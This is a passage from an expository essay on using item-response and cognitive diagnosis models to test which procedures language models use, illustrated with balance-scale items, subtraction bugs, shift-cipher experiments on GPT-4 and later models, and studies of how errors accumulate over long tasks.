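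Trace length can also reflect how familiar a problem is. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes together with the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm. The number of steps A\* needs exactly measures each maze's complexity. The length of the model's trace broadly tracked this number on new mazes of the same type, but the relationship disappeared on mazes of a different type. The model solved only 5 of 100 grids without walls, and on some it kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. A large commercial model with much more varied training may behave differently, but the experiment shows that a correlation on familiar problems may not extend to unfamiliar ones.

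The evaluator also needs to analyse correct and incorrect attempts separately. On the visual puzzles, Wang found that people's successful attempts lasted about 27 percent longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle. For language models, failed attempts had longer traces than successful ones. An operation that makes errors more common can therefore raise the average token count even if carrying it out takes no extra tokens. The evaluator can compare correct answers only, though this again selects the hard items that the model found manageable.

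Item length and presentation also matter. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people's response times correlated 0.67 with item length, so the study removed the effect of length before comparing people with models. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that preselecting one option as the default roughly tripled the amount of reasoning Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match between token counts and human response times on tasks with invented words.

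Despite these problems, token counts can give a second test of a Q-matrix. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several cognitive domains, found that average token use grew roughly exponentially with item difficulty. The evaluator can therefore regress the natural logarithm of the token count on the same columns used for accuracy, plus a column for item length. A coefficient of 0.4 for the number of rules would mean each additional rule multiplies the count by about 1.5. If each rule takes a fixed number of tokens under the process model, the raw count is the better measure. The evaluator should choose between the two before seeing the data.

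### Cognitive diagnosis models

Researchers have applied cognitive diagnosis models, a related family of methods, to language models much more often than they have applied the LLTM. These models also start from a Q-matrix, but they estimate which skills each solver has. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, use a simple version called DINA, in which a solver either has a skill or lacks it and an item requires all its listed skills. Suppose an item requires algebra and geometry. A solver with both skills might succeed 95 percent of the time, allowing for slips, while one who lacks either might succeed 10 percent of the time by guessing. The software searches for the skill profiles that make the observed answers most probable. The study's 28 skills allow about 268 million possible profiles, so the team had to develop a faster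 way to search.

| Study | Models | Items | Skills | Source of the Q-matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arda and colleagues | 3,811 | 9,523 | 100 | GPT-4o-mini's labels, grouped by a program |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,765 | 903 | 28 | similarity of question texts, revised using the answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | 41 | three mathematics benchmarks | 35 | a language model's labels, with expert checks |
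| Kuang and colleagues | 30 | 210 | 70 | experts |

*SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies. The team used GPT-4o-mini to list the skills that each existing benchmark question required. This produced 13,276 different descriptions, which a program merged into 100 skills. Three human annotators judged a sample of 780 pairs of skill and question, and a majority accepted 83.6 percent of the pairs. When the team retrained the system from different random starting points, the scores on each skill correlated 0.96 on average between runs. A rival system without a Q-matrix reached at most 0.43, even after the team aligned its results. However, any fixed Q-matrix ties each score to the same set of questions in every run, so a shuffled Q-matrix might produce nearly as stable scores.

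Predicting answers to questions left out of training is a stricter test. On these questions, the probabilities from Arda and colleagues' system ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The system without a Q-matrix reached 75 percent. The skill labels made the results easier to interpret but slightly worsened the predictions.

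Zhang and colleagues reached between 80 and 89 percent on the same measure. They also report that most ability scores correlated strongly with accuracy on the questions labeled with that ability. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the scores came from answers to those same questions.

*From Scores to Skills* (Kuang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) came closest to designing its items. Finance experts wrote three questions for each of 70 concepts, such as fixed assets and liabilities, from the Chinese accountancy exam. But these concepts are topics, so the Q-matrix records what each question is about and not what a solver has to do to answer it.

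Labelling existing questions by skill can hide differences between solution methods that questions designed around specific operations would reveal. Someone might label both x² − 5x + 6 = 0 and x² − 5x + 5 = 0 as "solving quadratic equations". A solver that tries small whole numbers will find the roots of the first, 2 and 3, but not those of the second, which aren't whole numbers. The quadratic formula works for both. A skill profile would record the solver that tries whole numbers as partly competent at quadratic equations. An evaluator with a process model would make whole-number roots a column in the Q-matrix and write matched equations with and without them.

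## Designing items on which rival procedures predict different results

Quadratic equations without whole-number roots distinguish a solver that uses the formula from one that tries small whole numbers, because only the formula solves them. In general, a set of items can test a claim about which procedure a solver uses only if rival procedures predict different difficulties or different wrong answers on those items. Adding items on which the rivals agree makes the estimated difficulties more precise but does not help show which procedure the solver uses. In the 1970s, researchers who studied children's reasoning built whole tests on this principle.

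### The balance scale

The psychologist Robert Siegler (1976), in *Three Aspects of Cognitive Development*, used a balance scale with four pegs on each side. He put weights on the pegs while the arm was locked, and children predicted which side would go down or whether the scale would stay level. Siegler wrote down four rules that they might follow:

- *Rule I*: compare the number of weights and ignore their distance from the middle.
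- *Rule II*: do the same, but compare the distances if the weights are equal.
- *Rule III*: consider both weight and distance, and guess if they favour different sides.
- *Rule IV*: multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the products, which is the correct method.

He then used six types of item. In the examples below, "3 on peg 2" means three weights on the second peg from the middle. The last four columns give the percentage of correct answers that each rule predicts.

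| Item type | Example (left, right) | I | II | III | IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything equal | 2 on peg 3, 2 on peg 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only weight differs | 3 on peg 2, 1 on peg 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only distance differs | 2 on peg 3, 2 on peg 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict, heavier side falls | 3 on peg 2, 1 on peg 3 | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict, farther side falls | 3 on peg 1, 1 on peg 4 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
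| Conflict, scale stays level | 3 on peg 2, 2 on peg 3 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |

On a test with equal numbers of each item type, Rules II and III would both produce a total score of 67 percent, but they can be distinguished by the pattern of scores across item types.

The rules also predict that a child who moves from Rule II to Rule III will get worse at conflict items in which the heavier side falls, because Rule II gives the right answer on these items, while a child using Rule III guesses. If children simply got better at the task with age, they would improve on every type of item. Siegler found the predicted decline, and he could match about nine in ten of his participants, aged 5 to 17, to one of the four rules.

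Such a match shows only that a rule fits better than the others on the list. Later researchers proposed that some children add weight and distance instead of multiplying them. Adding gives the right answer to all six examples in the table, so a child who adds would look like a user of Rule IV. An item with 3 weights on peg 2 of one side and 1 weight on peg 4 of the other can distinguish them. A child who adds gets 5 for both sides and predicts balance, while a child who multiplies gets 6 and 4 and predicts that the side with 3 weights will go down.

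### Subtraction bugs

Procedures that fail on the same items can still be distinguished if they produce different wrong answers. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (1978), John Seely Brown and Richard Burton argued that many pupils who get subtraction wrong are consistently following a slightly faulty procedure. They called these faults bugs, as in a computer program.

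The correct answer to 52 − 38 is 14. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column gets 26. A pupil who borrows for the units but forgets to reduce the tens gets 24. Both answers are wrong, so a scorer can tell the pupils apart only by looking at what they answered, not just whether it was correct.

The choice of numbers still matters. On 61 − 26, both pupils get 45. The two bugs give the same result on every two-digit item that requires borrowing and whose units digits differ by 5. A teacher who happened to use only such items could see that something was wrong with the pupils' borrowing but not which bug each pupil had.

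Brown and Burton represented subtraction as a program made of small parts, replaced individual parts with faulty ones and computed each version's answers. A researcher can do the same with any set of rival procedures before giving a test. If two procedures give the same answers to every item, the test needs different items to distinguish them.

### Ciphers as a test of language models

The best-developed example for language models uses shift ciphers. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, wrapping from *z* to *a*. With a shift of 3, *cat* becomes *fdw*, and the solver moves each letter back three places to decode it. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, is common online because people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions.

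Language models are trained mostly to predict the next word of internet text. From this, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that models would do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones, and better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text.

A shift cipher can test whether a solver counts along the alphabet or relies on examples from its training. A solver that counts should find a shift of 2 easier than a shift of 13, but one that relies on examples should find 13 easier because that shift is about 60 times as common in internet text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did much better with 13.

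To test the second prediction, McCoy and colleagues used ordinary news sentences and versions with unlikely words in scrambled order. An exact procedure would decode both equally well. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the likely sentences and 13 percent of the least likely ones. Some of its mistakes were fluent sentences with little connection to the cipher text. With a shift of 12, for example, it turned a sentence about something not being planned from the beginning into one about not being prepared for the apocalypse.

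The models had to answer without writing out any steps. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some items are harder than others, and using the same prompt for both kinds of item is enough to test that claim. This would be a poor way to find out whether the models can decode ciphers at all.

### Four processes and five predictors

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, studied what happens when GPT-4 does write out its steps. They considered four processes:

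- *Symbolic reasoning* applies the rule without error, so accuracy should be 100 percent everywhere.
- *Noisy reasoning* applies the rule but can go wrong at each step, so accuracy should fall as the number of steps rises.
- *Memorization* reproduces what the model learned from its training text, so accuracy should be highest for common shifts, above all 13.
- *Probabilistic reasoning* favours answers that are likely as text, so accuracy should be higher for likely words.

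The processes can occur together. A model might count letters with occasional slips and then lean towards a familiar word.

All the test words had seven letters and two tokens in GPT-4's tokenizer, so neither length nor token count could explain differences between them. The team ranked words by the log probability a language model assigned them, picked five evenly spaced values, and took the 150 words nearest each value. They enciphered words with shifts from 1 to 25.

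The study compared four prompts for decoding words written in a shift cipher. One gave a worked example without steps. Another showed how to decode the word letter by letter. A third showed how to turn each letter into a number, subtract the shift and turn the result back into a letter. The last used no letters and asked for the same subtraction on a series of numbers.

For the letter-by-letter prompt, they fitted a logistic regression to GPT-4's right and wrong answers, which is the design for one model and many items described in the previous section. It had five predictors:

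| Predictor | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| Log probability of the correct word | probabilistic reasoning |
| Frequency of the shift in web text | memorization |
| Shift level | noisy reasoning, counting backward |
| Shorter distance, backward or forward | noisy reasoning, taking the shorter way |
| Log probability of the enciphered text | a control for unusual input |

The shorter distance is included because the alphabet wraps around. Moving a letter back 25 places has the same result as moving it forward one place.

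### A worked prediction table

Suppose a model decodes each letter by moving one place at a time through the alphabet, makes a mistake on 2 percent of these moves, and gets the word wrong if it makes any mistake. A seven-letter word with a shift of 1 takes 7 moves, so the chance of success is 0.98⁷, or 87 percent. With a shift of 13 it takes 91 moves, and the chance is 0.98⁹¹, or 16 percent. With a shift of 25, the chance is 3 percent if the model moves backward, which takes 175 moves, but 87 percent if it moves forward, which takes only 7.

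| Shift | Exact rule | Counting backward only | Counting the shorter way | Memory of common ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 87% | 87% | fairly high |
| 4 | 100% | 57% | 57% | low |
| 12 | 100% | 18% | 18% | low |
| 13 | 100% | 16% | 16% | highest |
| 20 | 100% | 6% | 43% | low |
| 25 | 100% | 3% | 87% | low |

The 2 percent is an assumption, but the order of the predictions does not depend on it. Shifts above 13 distinguish the two ways of counting, and a shift of 13 distinguishes counting from memory. None of the predictions depends on the word, so if accuracy rises with the word's probability, something else must be involved.

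The regression can also separate the two ways of counting because shift level and shorter distance are uncorrelated over shifts 1 to 25. Shifts 1 and 25 both have a distance of 1, shifts 2 and 24 both have a distance of 2, and so on. Each pair averages 13, and the one unpaired shift is 13 itself, so the average shift is the same at every distance. If the team had used only shifts 1 to 13, the two columns would have been identical, and no number of answers could have separated the two ways of counting.

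### What GPT-4 did

Without written steps, GPT-4 got no words right at most shifts, but with the letter-by-letter prompt it got an average of 32 percent right. Accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12, jumped at 13 and rose again towards 25. GPT-4 could not have been only counting backward, because accuracy recovered at high shifts, and its errors at low shifts rule out an exact rule. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B showed similar patterns.

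All the predictors except the control were significant, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁵. The paper gives no coefficients, so we can't tell how much difficulty an extra place adds. It shows the fit only as a graph, in which the regression follows the main ups and downs of GPT-4's accuracy.

The p-values also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Shift level, shorter distance and frequency differ only between shifts, so there are really 25 cases for these three predictors, however many words GPT-4 decoded. By the formula for meaningless Q-matrices, three random columns would explain on average 3/24, or 12.5 percent, of the variance between 25 shifts. The evidence for memorization depends mostly on shift 13, because the other common shifts, 1 and 3, are also easy to decode by counting.

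GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the version with numbers. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that it had the core abilities needed to decode the words, so pure symbolic reasoning would have given a perfect score. But the number prompt supplied a formula. Subtracting 13 from a number is one operation, while moving back 13 letters may take 13 operations, so GPT-4 could be excellent at subtraction but poor at shifting letters. The two tasks may therefore need different Q-matrices even though they have the same structure.

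Other experiments tested whether the written letters mattered. When the prompt told GPT-4 to work out each letter but write an asterisk in its place, accuracy fell to about what it was without any steps, and many of its answers were words related to ciphers and computing, such as *encryption*. But GPT-4 did about as well when the worked example had errors, either random letters or a shift of 14 where the instructions said 13. The example seems to have served mainly to show the format.

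### Where the errors arose

The written letters show where word probability had its effect. The next table covers 100 words in each column, taken from the most and least probable groups.

| | Shift 4, probable | Shift 4, improbable | Shift 13, probable | Shift 13, improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All written letters correct | 26 | 21 | 16 | 16 |
| Final answer correct | 53 | 8 | 70 | 26 |
| Wrong letters, correct answer | 34 | 1 | 55 | 19 |
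| Correct letters, wrong answer | 7 | 14 | 1 | 9 |

GPT-4 wrote the letters about equally well for probable and improbable words, and the large difference appeared when it put them together. If the letters spelled *staz*, it might answer *stay*, which corrects an error if the right word is *stay* but introduces one if it is *staz*. The study's often-cited range of 26 to 70 percent comes from the two groups with a shift of 13. Prabhakar and colleagues write that final answers were generally less accurate than the written letters, but among these four groups this was true only of improbable words with a shift of 4.

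The same table can be used to check the counting model. With an error rate of 2 percent per move, the model predicts that all seven letters will be correct 16 percent of the time at a shift of 13, exactly the observed rate. But it also predicts 57 percent at a shift of 4, where GPT-4 scored only 26 and 21 percent. Testing only a shift of 13 could therefore have seemed to confirm the model. An error rate of 5 percent fits the results at a shift of 4 but predicts only about 1 percent at 13. Something other than counting must have helped GPT-4 at a shift of 13, even while it was writing the individual letters.

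### One predictor, several processes

Memory is the obvious explanation for the jump in accuracy at a shift of 13, but GPT-4 also sometimes confused shifting forward with shifting back. With a shift of 20, the letter *w* should become *c*, either by going back 20 places or forward 6. If the model goes forward 20 instead, it gets *q*. For shifts from 20 to 23, GPT-4's wrong letters clustered where this mistake would put them. As with the subtraction bugs, the errors are better evidence of the procedure than the error rate is. At a shift of 13, the mistake doesn't change the answer, because going forward 13 places gives the same letter as going back 13. This could account for part of the jump.

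Accuracy could jump at a shift of 13 in English because that shift is the most common, or because it is the only one for which shifting in the wrong direction still gives the right answer. The predictor for frequency cannot distinguish these explanations, but a test in Greek could. The Greek alphabet has 24 letters, so direction doesn't matter for a shift of 12, which is presumably much rarer online than rot-13. If accuracy also jumped at 12 in Greek, harmless confusion about direction would be the better explanation.

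The corrected answers do favour memory. When GPT-4 had written at least one wrong letter for an improbable word, it still gave the right answer in 19 of 84 cases at a shift of 13, but in only 1 of 79 at a shift of 4. A preference for probable words can't explain this, because the right answers were improbable words. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that at 13 GPT-4 could also go straight from the enciphered word to the answer. It is also possible that GPT-4 wrote fewer wrong letters per word at 13, which made the words easier to correct.

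The effect of word probability also has more than one possible cause. The model may be biased toward likely words when it generates its answer, or it may have seen the enciphered forms of common words in training. McCoy and colleagues raise the second possibility, noting that a model is more likely to have seen *time* in cipher than *emit*. Shorter distance could likewise affect accuracy either because the model counts or because letters that are close in the alphabet often appear close together in text, which would make those pairs easier to recall.

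A significant predictor thus shows that the model's success depends on a feature of the items, but several processes may depend on the same feature. The regression also can't show whether GPT-4 used one procedure with several influences or different procedures on different items. Prabhakar and colleagues' summary, that GPT-4 combines memory, probability and noisy reasoning, is a reasonable description of what affected its accuracy, but not yet a model of the steps it took.

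### Later models

GPT-4's scores are out of date, but some of the same effects appeared in early reasoning models. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave the cipher sentences to a preview version of OpenAI's o1, which writes a long hidden reasoning trace. The model decoded 92 percent of the most probable sentences and 47 percent of the least probable.

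o1-preview did about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13 when the sentences were probable, but better with 13 when they were less probable. Even where its accuracy was nearly the same, it used far more tokens for a shift of 12. Counting predicts slightly more work for 13, so the result is evidence against counting alone. Memory of the 13 shift would explain it, but so would extra checking of the direction at 12, which is unnecessary at 13 because both directions give the same letter.

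McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations for o1-preview's sensitivity to probability. Likely text may be easier to generate, or the model may compare several possible solutions and choose the one with the most plausible answer. Both predict higher accuracy and fewer tokens for likely sentences, so these items can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Other cipher studies from 2025 measured performance without comparing procedures. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found that models with excellent scores on more complex benchmarks still struggled with freshly generated shift ciphers. In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) gave models three examples from which to work out the cipher. On rot-13, the full version of o1 decoded 60 percent of the texts, DeepSeek-R1 73 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 83 percent. The texts averaged 134 characters and a single wrong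 character counted as failure, so these scores are not comparable with those for seven-letter words.

*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) provides a closer comparison. It used seven-letter words from Prabhakar and colleagues' most probable group, with 25 words at each of 25 shifts. With a short prompt to think step by step, GPT-4o decoded 79.5 percent of the words and OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high effort setting, decoded 98.4 percent. o3-mini made 10 errors in 625 items, too few to estimate the effects of five predictors. The study left out improbable words, so it can't show whether o3-mini had stopped depending on word probability.

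Chen and colleagues also found errors that a table of shifts and word probabilities would not show. With a shift of 10, GPT-4o often got the positions of *s* and *t* in the alphabet wrong, so its success depended on which letters a word contained. With a different prompt but the same effort setting, o3-mini's score fell from 98.4 to 24.6 percent, largely because its answers did not follow the required format.

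### Removing the evidence or reversing its direction

Items with no correct answer can reveal which answers a model favours when the evidence doesn't distinguish between them. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random strings fit all 26 possible shifts (including 0) equally well, so a solver that used only the evidence would spread its answers evenly. Each model instead favoured some shifts over others, in its own pattern.

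These differences are a problem for the frequency predictor, which assigns every model the same values from one collection of web text. An evaluator could instead use random strings to measure each model's preferences, and try those preferences as a column in the Q-matrix. But naming a shift is a different task from decoding a word with a known shift, so the preferences might not apply to decoding.

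For stronger models, an evaluator can look for tasks in which a shortcut leads to a specific wrong answer. *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (Zhang, Aycock and Miyao, 2026) gave models sentences in an unnamed language with translations and asked about the unnamed language's grammar, such as whether the verb comes last. A model could answer by analysing the sentences, by recognising the language and recalling its grammar, or by copying the grammar of the language used for the translations.

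To separate analysis from recall, the team shuffled the translations so that they no longer matched the sentences. Shuffling should lower the accuracy of a model that compares sentences with their translations, but not that of a model that relies on recall. With up to 128 sentence pairs, shuffling changed the accuracy of the two open-weight models by at most 0.6 percentage points, which suggests that they relied on recall.

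The team then disguised the languages by replacing their letters. Before this change, Google's Gemma 4 could name 64 percent of the languages in this part of the study, and afterward it could name none. With 128 pairs, shuffling the translations now lowered its accuracy by 5.3 points, so the model was using them. The drop could reflect either analysis or copying the grammar of the translations, because both would work less well if the pairs no longer matched.

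The decisive items were those where the language being analyzed and the language of the translations differ in word order. Japanese puts the verb last. When the translations were in Japanese, Gemma 4 answered that the verb comes last for 74 percent of the languages in which it doesn't, compared with 15 percent when it saw no translations. On items where both languages put the verb last, copying the Japanese word order would have produced correct answers and been mistaken for analysis.

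## Testing whether steps add, multiply or differ between solvers

Even if a Q-matrix lists the right operations, the LLTM may combine them in the wrong way. It adds their difficulties on the log-odds scale. But if a solver has to get every step right, and success at one step does not affect the next, the probabilities multiply. Suppose each step succeeds 90 percent of the time:

| Steps | Chance that all succeed | Log-odds |
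|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

Going from one step to three lowers the log-odds of success by 0.60 per step, while going from three to six lowers them by only 0.29 per step. If a researcher estimated the LLTM's single value per step from items with one and three steps, the model would predict a 31 percent success rate on six-step items, far below the true 53 percent.

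Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so every step lowers the log probability of success by 0.105. A researcher who thinks steps multiply can therefore keep the Q-matrix and model log probabilities instead of log-odds. The two scales are nearly identical for very hard items, so the test needs some easy items to tell the two models apart.

The correlation that researchers usually report does little to show whether steps add or multiply. Across items with one to six of these steps, the number of steps correlates −0.98 with the log-odds, so an LLTM would reproduce the difficulties almost perfectly even though the steps multiply. Plotting the log-odds against the number of steps and looking for a bend is a better test.

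### Models in which every step must succeed

Embretson published a model of this kind in 1980, under the name Susan Whitely. In her multicomponent latent trait model, each solver has a separate ability for each component of the task, and each item has a separate difficulty for each component. For an item with two components:

P(correct) = P(component 1) × P(component 2)

The probability of success on each component follows the Rasch formula. Suppose both components of an item have a difficulty of 0. A solver with an ability of 1 on both has a 0.73 × 0.73, or 53 percent, chance of solving the item. A solver with abilities of 3 and −1 has the same average ability but only a 0.95 × 0.27, or 26 percent, chance, because strength in one component can't make up for weakness in the other. The LLTM gives each solver a single ability, so it can't represent this difference.

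Whitely also gave people the components as separate subtasks, which made it possible to estimate each factor directly. An evaluator can easily do the same with a language model by asking for each step in a fresh conversation.

The least squares distance method, which Dimitrov proposed in 2007, needs only the answers to whole items. The researcher fits a model such as the Rasch model and calculates each item's success rate at a given ability. Suppose the rates are 90 percent for an item that needs operation A, 80 percent for one that needs B and 70 percent for one that needs both. If the probabilities multiplied exactly, the third rate would be 72 percent. The method takes the logarithms of the rates and finds the success probabilities for A and B that best fit all three items, here 89 and 79 percent. It then does the same at other ability levels.

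### Adding and multiplying on matrix items

Preuß and Preckel compared this method with the LLTM on matrix items. They expected multiplication to work better because, in Carpenter, Just and Shell's theory, a solver who misses one rule or loses track of it cannot complete the answer. Their data came from 633 high-ability people, mostly from German schools and clubs for the gifted. Of the 26 items, 18 fitted the Rasch model. The nine components in the Q-matrix were five kinds of rule and four design features, such as overlapping or merged figures.

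| Correlation with item difficulties | Paper test | Online test, other people |
|---|---|---|
| LLTM (steps add) | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Least squares distance method (steps multiply) | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Preuß and Preckel consider two reasons why the multiplicative model might do worse in this comparison even if it is correct. First, people who miss a rule might use the rules they did find to eliminate answer options, and still answer the item correctly. But the researchers had designed the wrong options to prevent this, and had added an option stating that none of the others was correct. Second, the least squares method might be at fault, because it estimates each item separately and does nothing to avoid fitting noise. When the researchers let items differ in discrimination, the method's difficulty ranking of the nine components was almost unrelated to the earlier ranking (a rank correlation of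 0.01).

They doubt that this instability explains the whole result, partly because an ordinary regression showed no interactions between rules and design features. They conclude that the two contribute to difficulty largely independently.

The evidence is weaker than the gap between 0.91 and 0.70 suggests. A Q-matrix with nine meaningless columns would on average explain 9/17, or 53 percent, of the variance in 18 item difficulties, and about 5 percent of such matrices would explain more than 79 percent. The LLTM explained 83 percent, only slightly more. The online sample can't rule out a chance fit, because those people answered the same items. Preuß and Preckel also note that dropping the eight items that did not fit the Rasch model may have favoured the LLTM, which is built on it. A regression on 18 items could also easily miss an interaction. A test with fewer components and several items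 at each number of rules would be more decisive.

### Do language models err at a constant rate?

How errors build up matters more when a task has hundreds of steps. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, multiplying the step probabilities gives a success probability of pⁿ for the whole task. This falls to 50 percent after 69 steps when p is 0.99, and after 693 steps when p is 0.999. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula, assuming that the error rate is constant and independent from step to step and that the model never corrects itself.

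Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant failure rate fitted results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. If the failure rate is constant, the length at which a system succeeds 80 percent of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50 percent of the time. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported a ratio between a quarter and a sixth. Ord (2026) abandoned the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds.

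A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern, as Ord had pointed out in a footnote to the first paper. Suppose steps succeed 99 percent of the time in half the tasks and 90 percent of the time in the other half. Average success is 63 percent for tasks with ten steps and 47 percent for tasks with twenty. The second ten steps then appear to succeed about 75 percent of the time (47/63), compared with 63 percent for the first ten, even though the error rate never changes within any task.

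*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's cannot rule out a risk of failure that rises within each task, and uses repeated runs to learn more. If the risk is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. If two short successes are more likely, the risk rises with length. Zhao found no model whose risk clearly fell. In METR's older data, the risk appeared to rise for the five strongest models. In the newer data, this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. Even a rising risk might only mean that difficulty for the AI grows faster than human working time. Zhao recommends running the same task at several lengths.

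### Scoring each step

Sinha and colleagues did this with a task whose steps are all alike. The model gets a list of words with a number for each. At every turn it looks up one word and adds its number to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best model tested without a reasoning trace, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in less than half of its runs. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on.

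To find out why, the team replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors in the history, the worse the model did at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, smaller models got worse, while the largest were nearly perfect. Qwen3 models that wrote a reasoning trace were unaffected by errors in the history. This may be because of their training, or because their earlier traces were no longer in the context.

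These two causes of decline affect the equation differently. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) models the effect of earlier errors with an error rate that grows by a fixed percentage per step. If it starts at 1 percent and grows by 5 percent per step, it reaches 11 percent at step 50. But if a single error ruins the item, this growth doesn't affect the score. A run that is still perfect has no earlier errors to influence it, so the chance of finishing without an error is still pⁿ. This formula fails only if the error rate rises even after a series of correct steps.

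Such a rise seems to occur on some tasks. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, shift letters by one place, add long numbers and multiply strings of symbols used in quantum mechanics. In all 19 model-task combinations they analysed, the share of perfect answers fell faster as problems got longer than it would with a constant error rate. They attribute this to errors at some positions affecting others. For the reason just given, errors in the written answer can't be the whole explanation. Every position may be harder in a longer problem, or the models may have made mistakes in hidden reasoning before they wrote the answer.

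Gemini 2.5 Pro could multiply strings of about 80 symbols with 50 percent success, and solving each half separately raised that length to about 136. Its rate of getting both halves right was close to the product of the success rates for each half, as expected if the halves are independent. For the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 25 to 31 percent below the product. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that took splitting much further and solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with over a million moves.

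Operations within the same task can also have different error patterns. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested the small model Qwen3-8B on 400 records in a row. For each record, the model had to advance a counter, copy a code, add two numbers and flag codes it had seen before.

- The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps.
- Errors in copying and adding stayed between 0.37 and 0.49 percent per step.
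- Errors in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19 percent per step in the first half to 1.1 percent in the second.

This last increase came from false alarms and from misses on codes that had last appeared at least 150 records earlier. For codes that had appeared 5 or 40 records earlier, the model missed no more in the second half than in the first. A Q-matrix for this task should have a column for the distance between repeats, because the number of steps alone would not capture what makes recognition hard.

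### When models correct themselves

Serval also changed the count in the model's earlier answer to one that was 10 too high, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Self-correction is more common in practical tasks. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in records of AI systems using websites and desktop programs. The systems recovered from 725 of them without help. The recovery rate ranged from 33 to 66 percent across four models, one of which had different tasks from the rest. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that models trained to write reasoning traces recovered two to three times as often as ordinary ones on problems that reward step-by-step work, but less often on a test of logical reading.

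The equation can keep the same form even when a solver recovers from errors. If a solver makes an error at 10 percent of steps and repairs half of them, each step effectively succeeds 95 percent of the time. Six steps then succeed with probability 0.95⁶, or 74 percent, compared with 53 percent without repairs. A solver that makes half as many errors and repairs none would have the same expected accuracy on final answers, so the evaluator has to score the intermediate steps to separate errors from repairs.

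If errors become more likely at later steps, steps whose success probabilities multiply can look as if their difficulties add. Suppose a solver has to get every step right, and succeeds at the first step 90 percent of the time, the second 92 percent, and later steps less and less often, down to 69 percent for the sixth. With the right values in between, each extra step lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by exactly 0.60, so the LLTM would fit perfectly.

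If the steps can be scored, the evaluator can treat each one as an item whose difficulty depends on what came before. *A Bayesian Generalized Explanatory Item Response Model to Account for Learning* gives equations for this, designed for people who practise an operation during a test. The equations subtract one amount from an operation's difficulty for each earlier use in a correct answer and another for each earlier use in a wrong answer. For a language model influenced by its own errors, the second amount should be negative, meaning that each error makes the operation harder.

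### Groups that use different procedures

So far, all solvers have used the same steps. Suppose instead that half of a group of solvers add numbers column by column and find carrying hard, while the other half recall familiar sums and find rare ones hard. In this invented example, each difficulty lowers the log-odds by 2:

| Type of sum | Column method | Recall | Average | Log-odds of the average |
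|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, no carrying | 73% | 73% | 73% | 1 |
| Common, carrying | 27% | 73% | 50% | 0 |
| Rare, no carrying | 73% | 27% | 50% | 0 |
| Rare, carrying | 27% | 27% | 27% | −1 |

The averages fit an LLTM perfectly, with carrying and rarity each adding 1 unit of difficulty. But for each solver, one feature adds 2 units and the other adds none. Comparing high and low scorers, as Baghaei and Kubinger did, would probably not reveal this, because total scores are distributed the same way among solvers affected by carrying and solvers affected by rarity.

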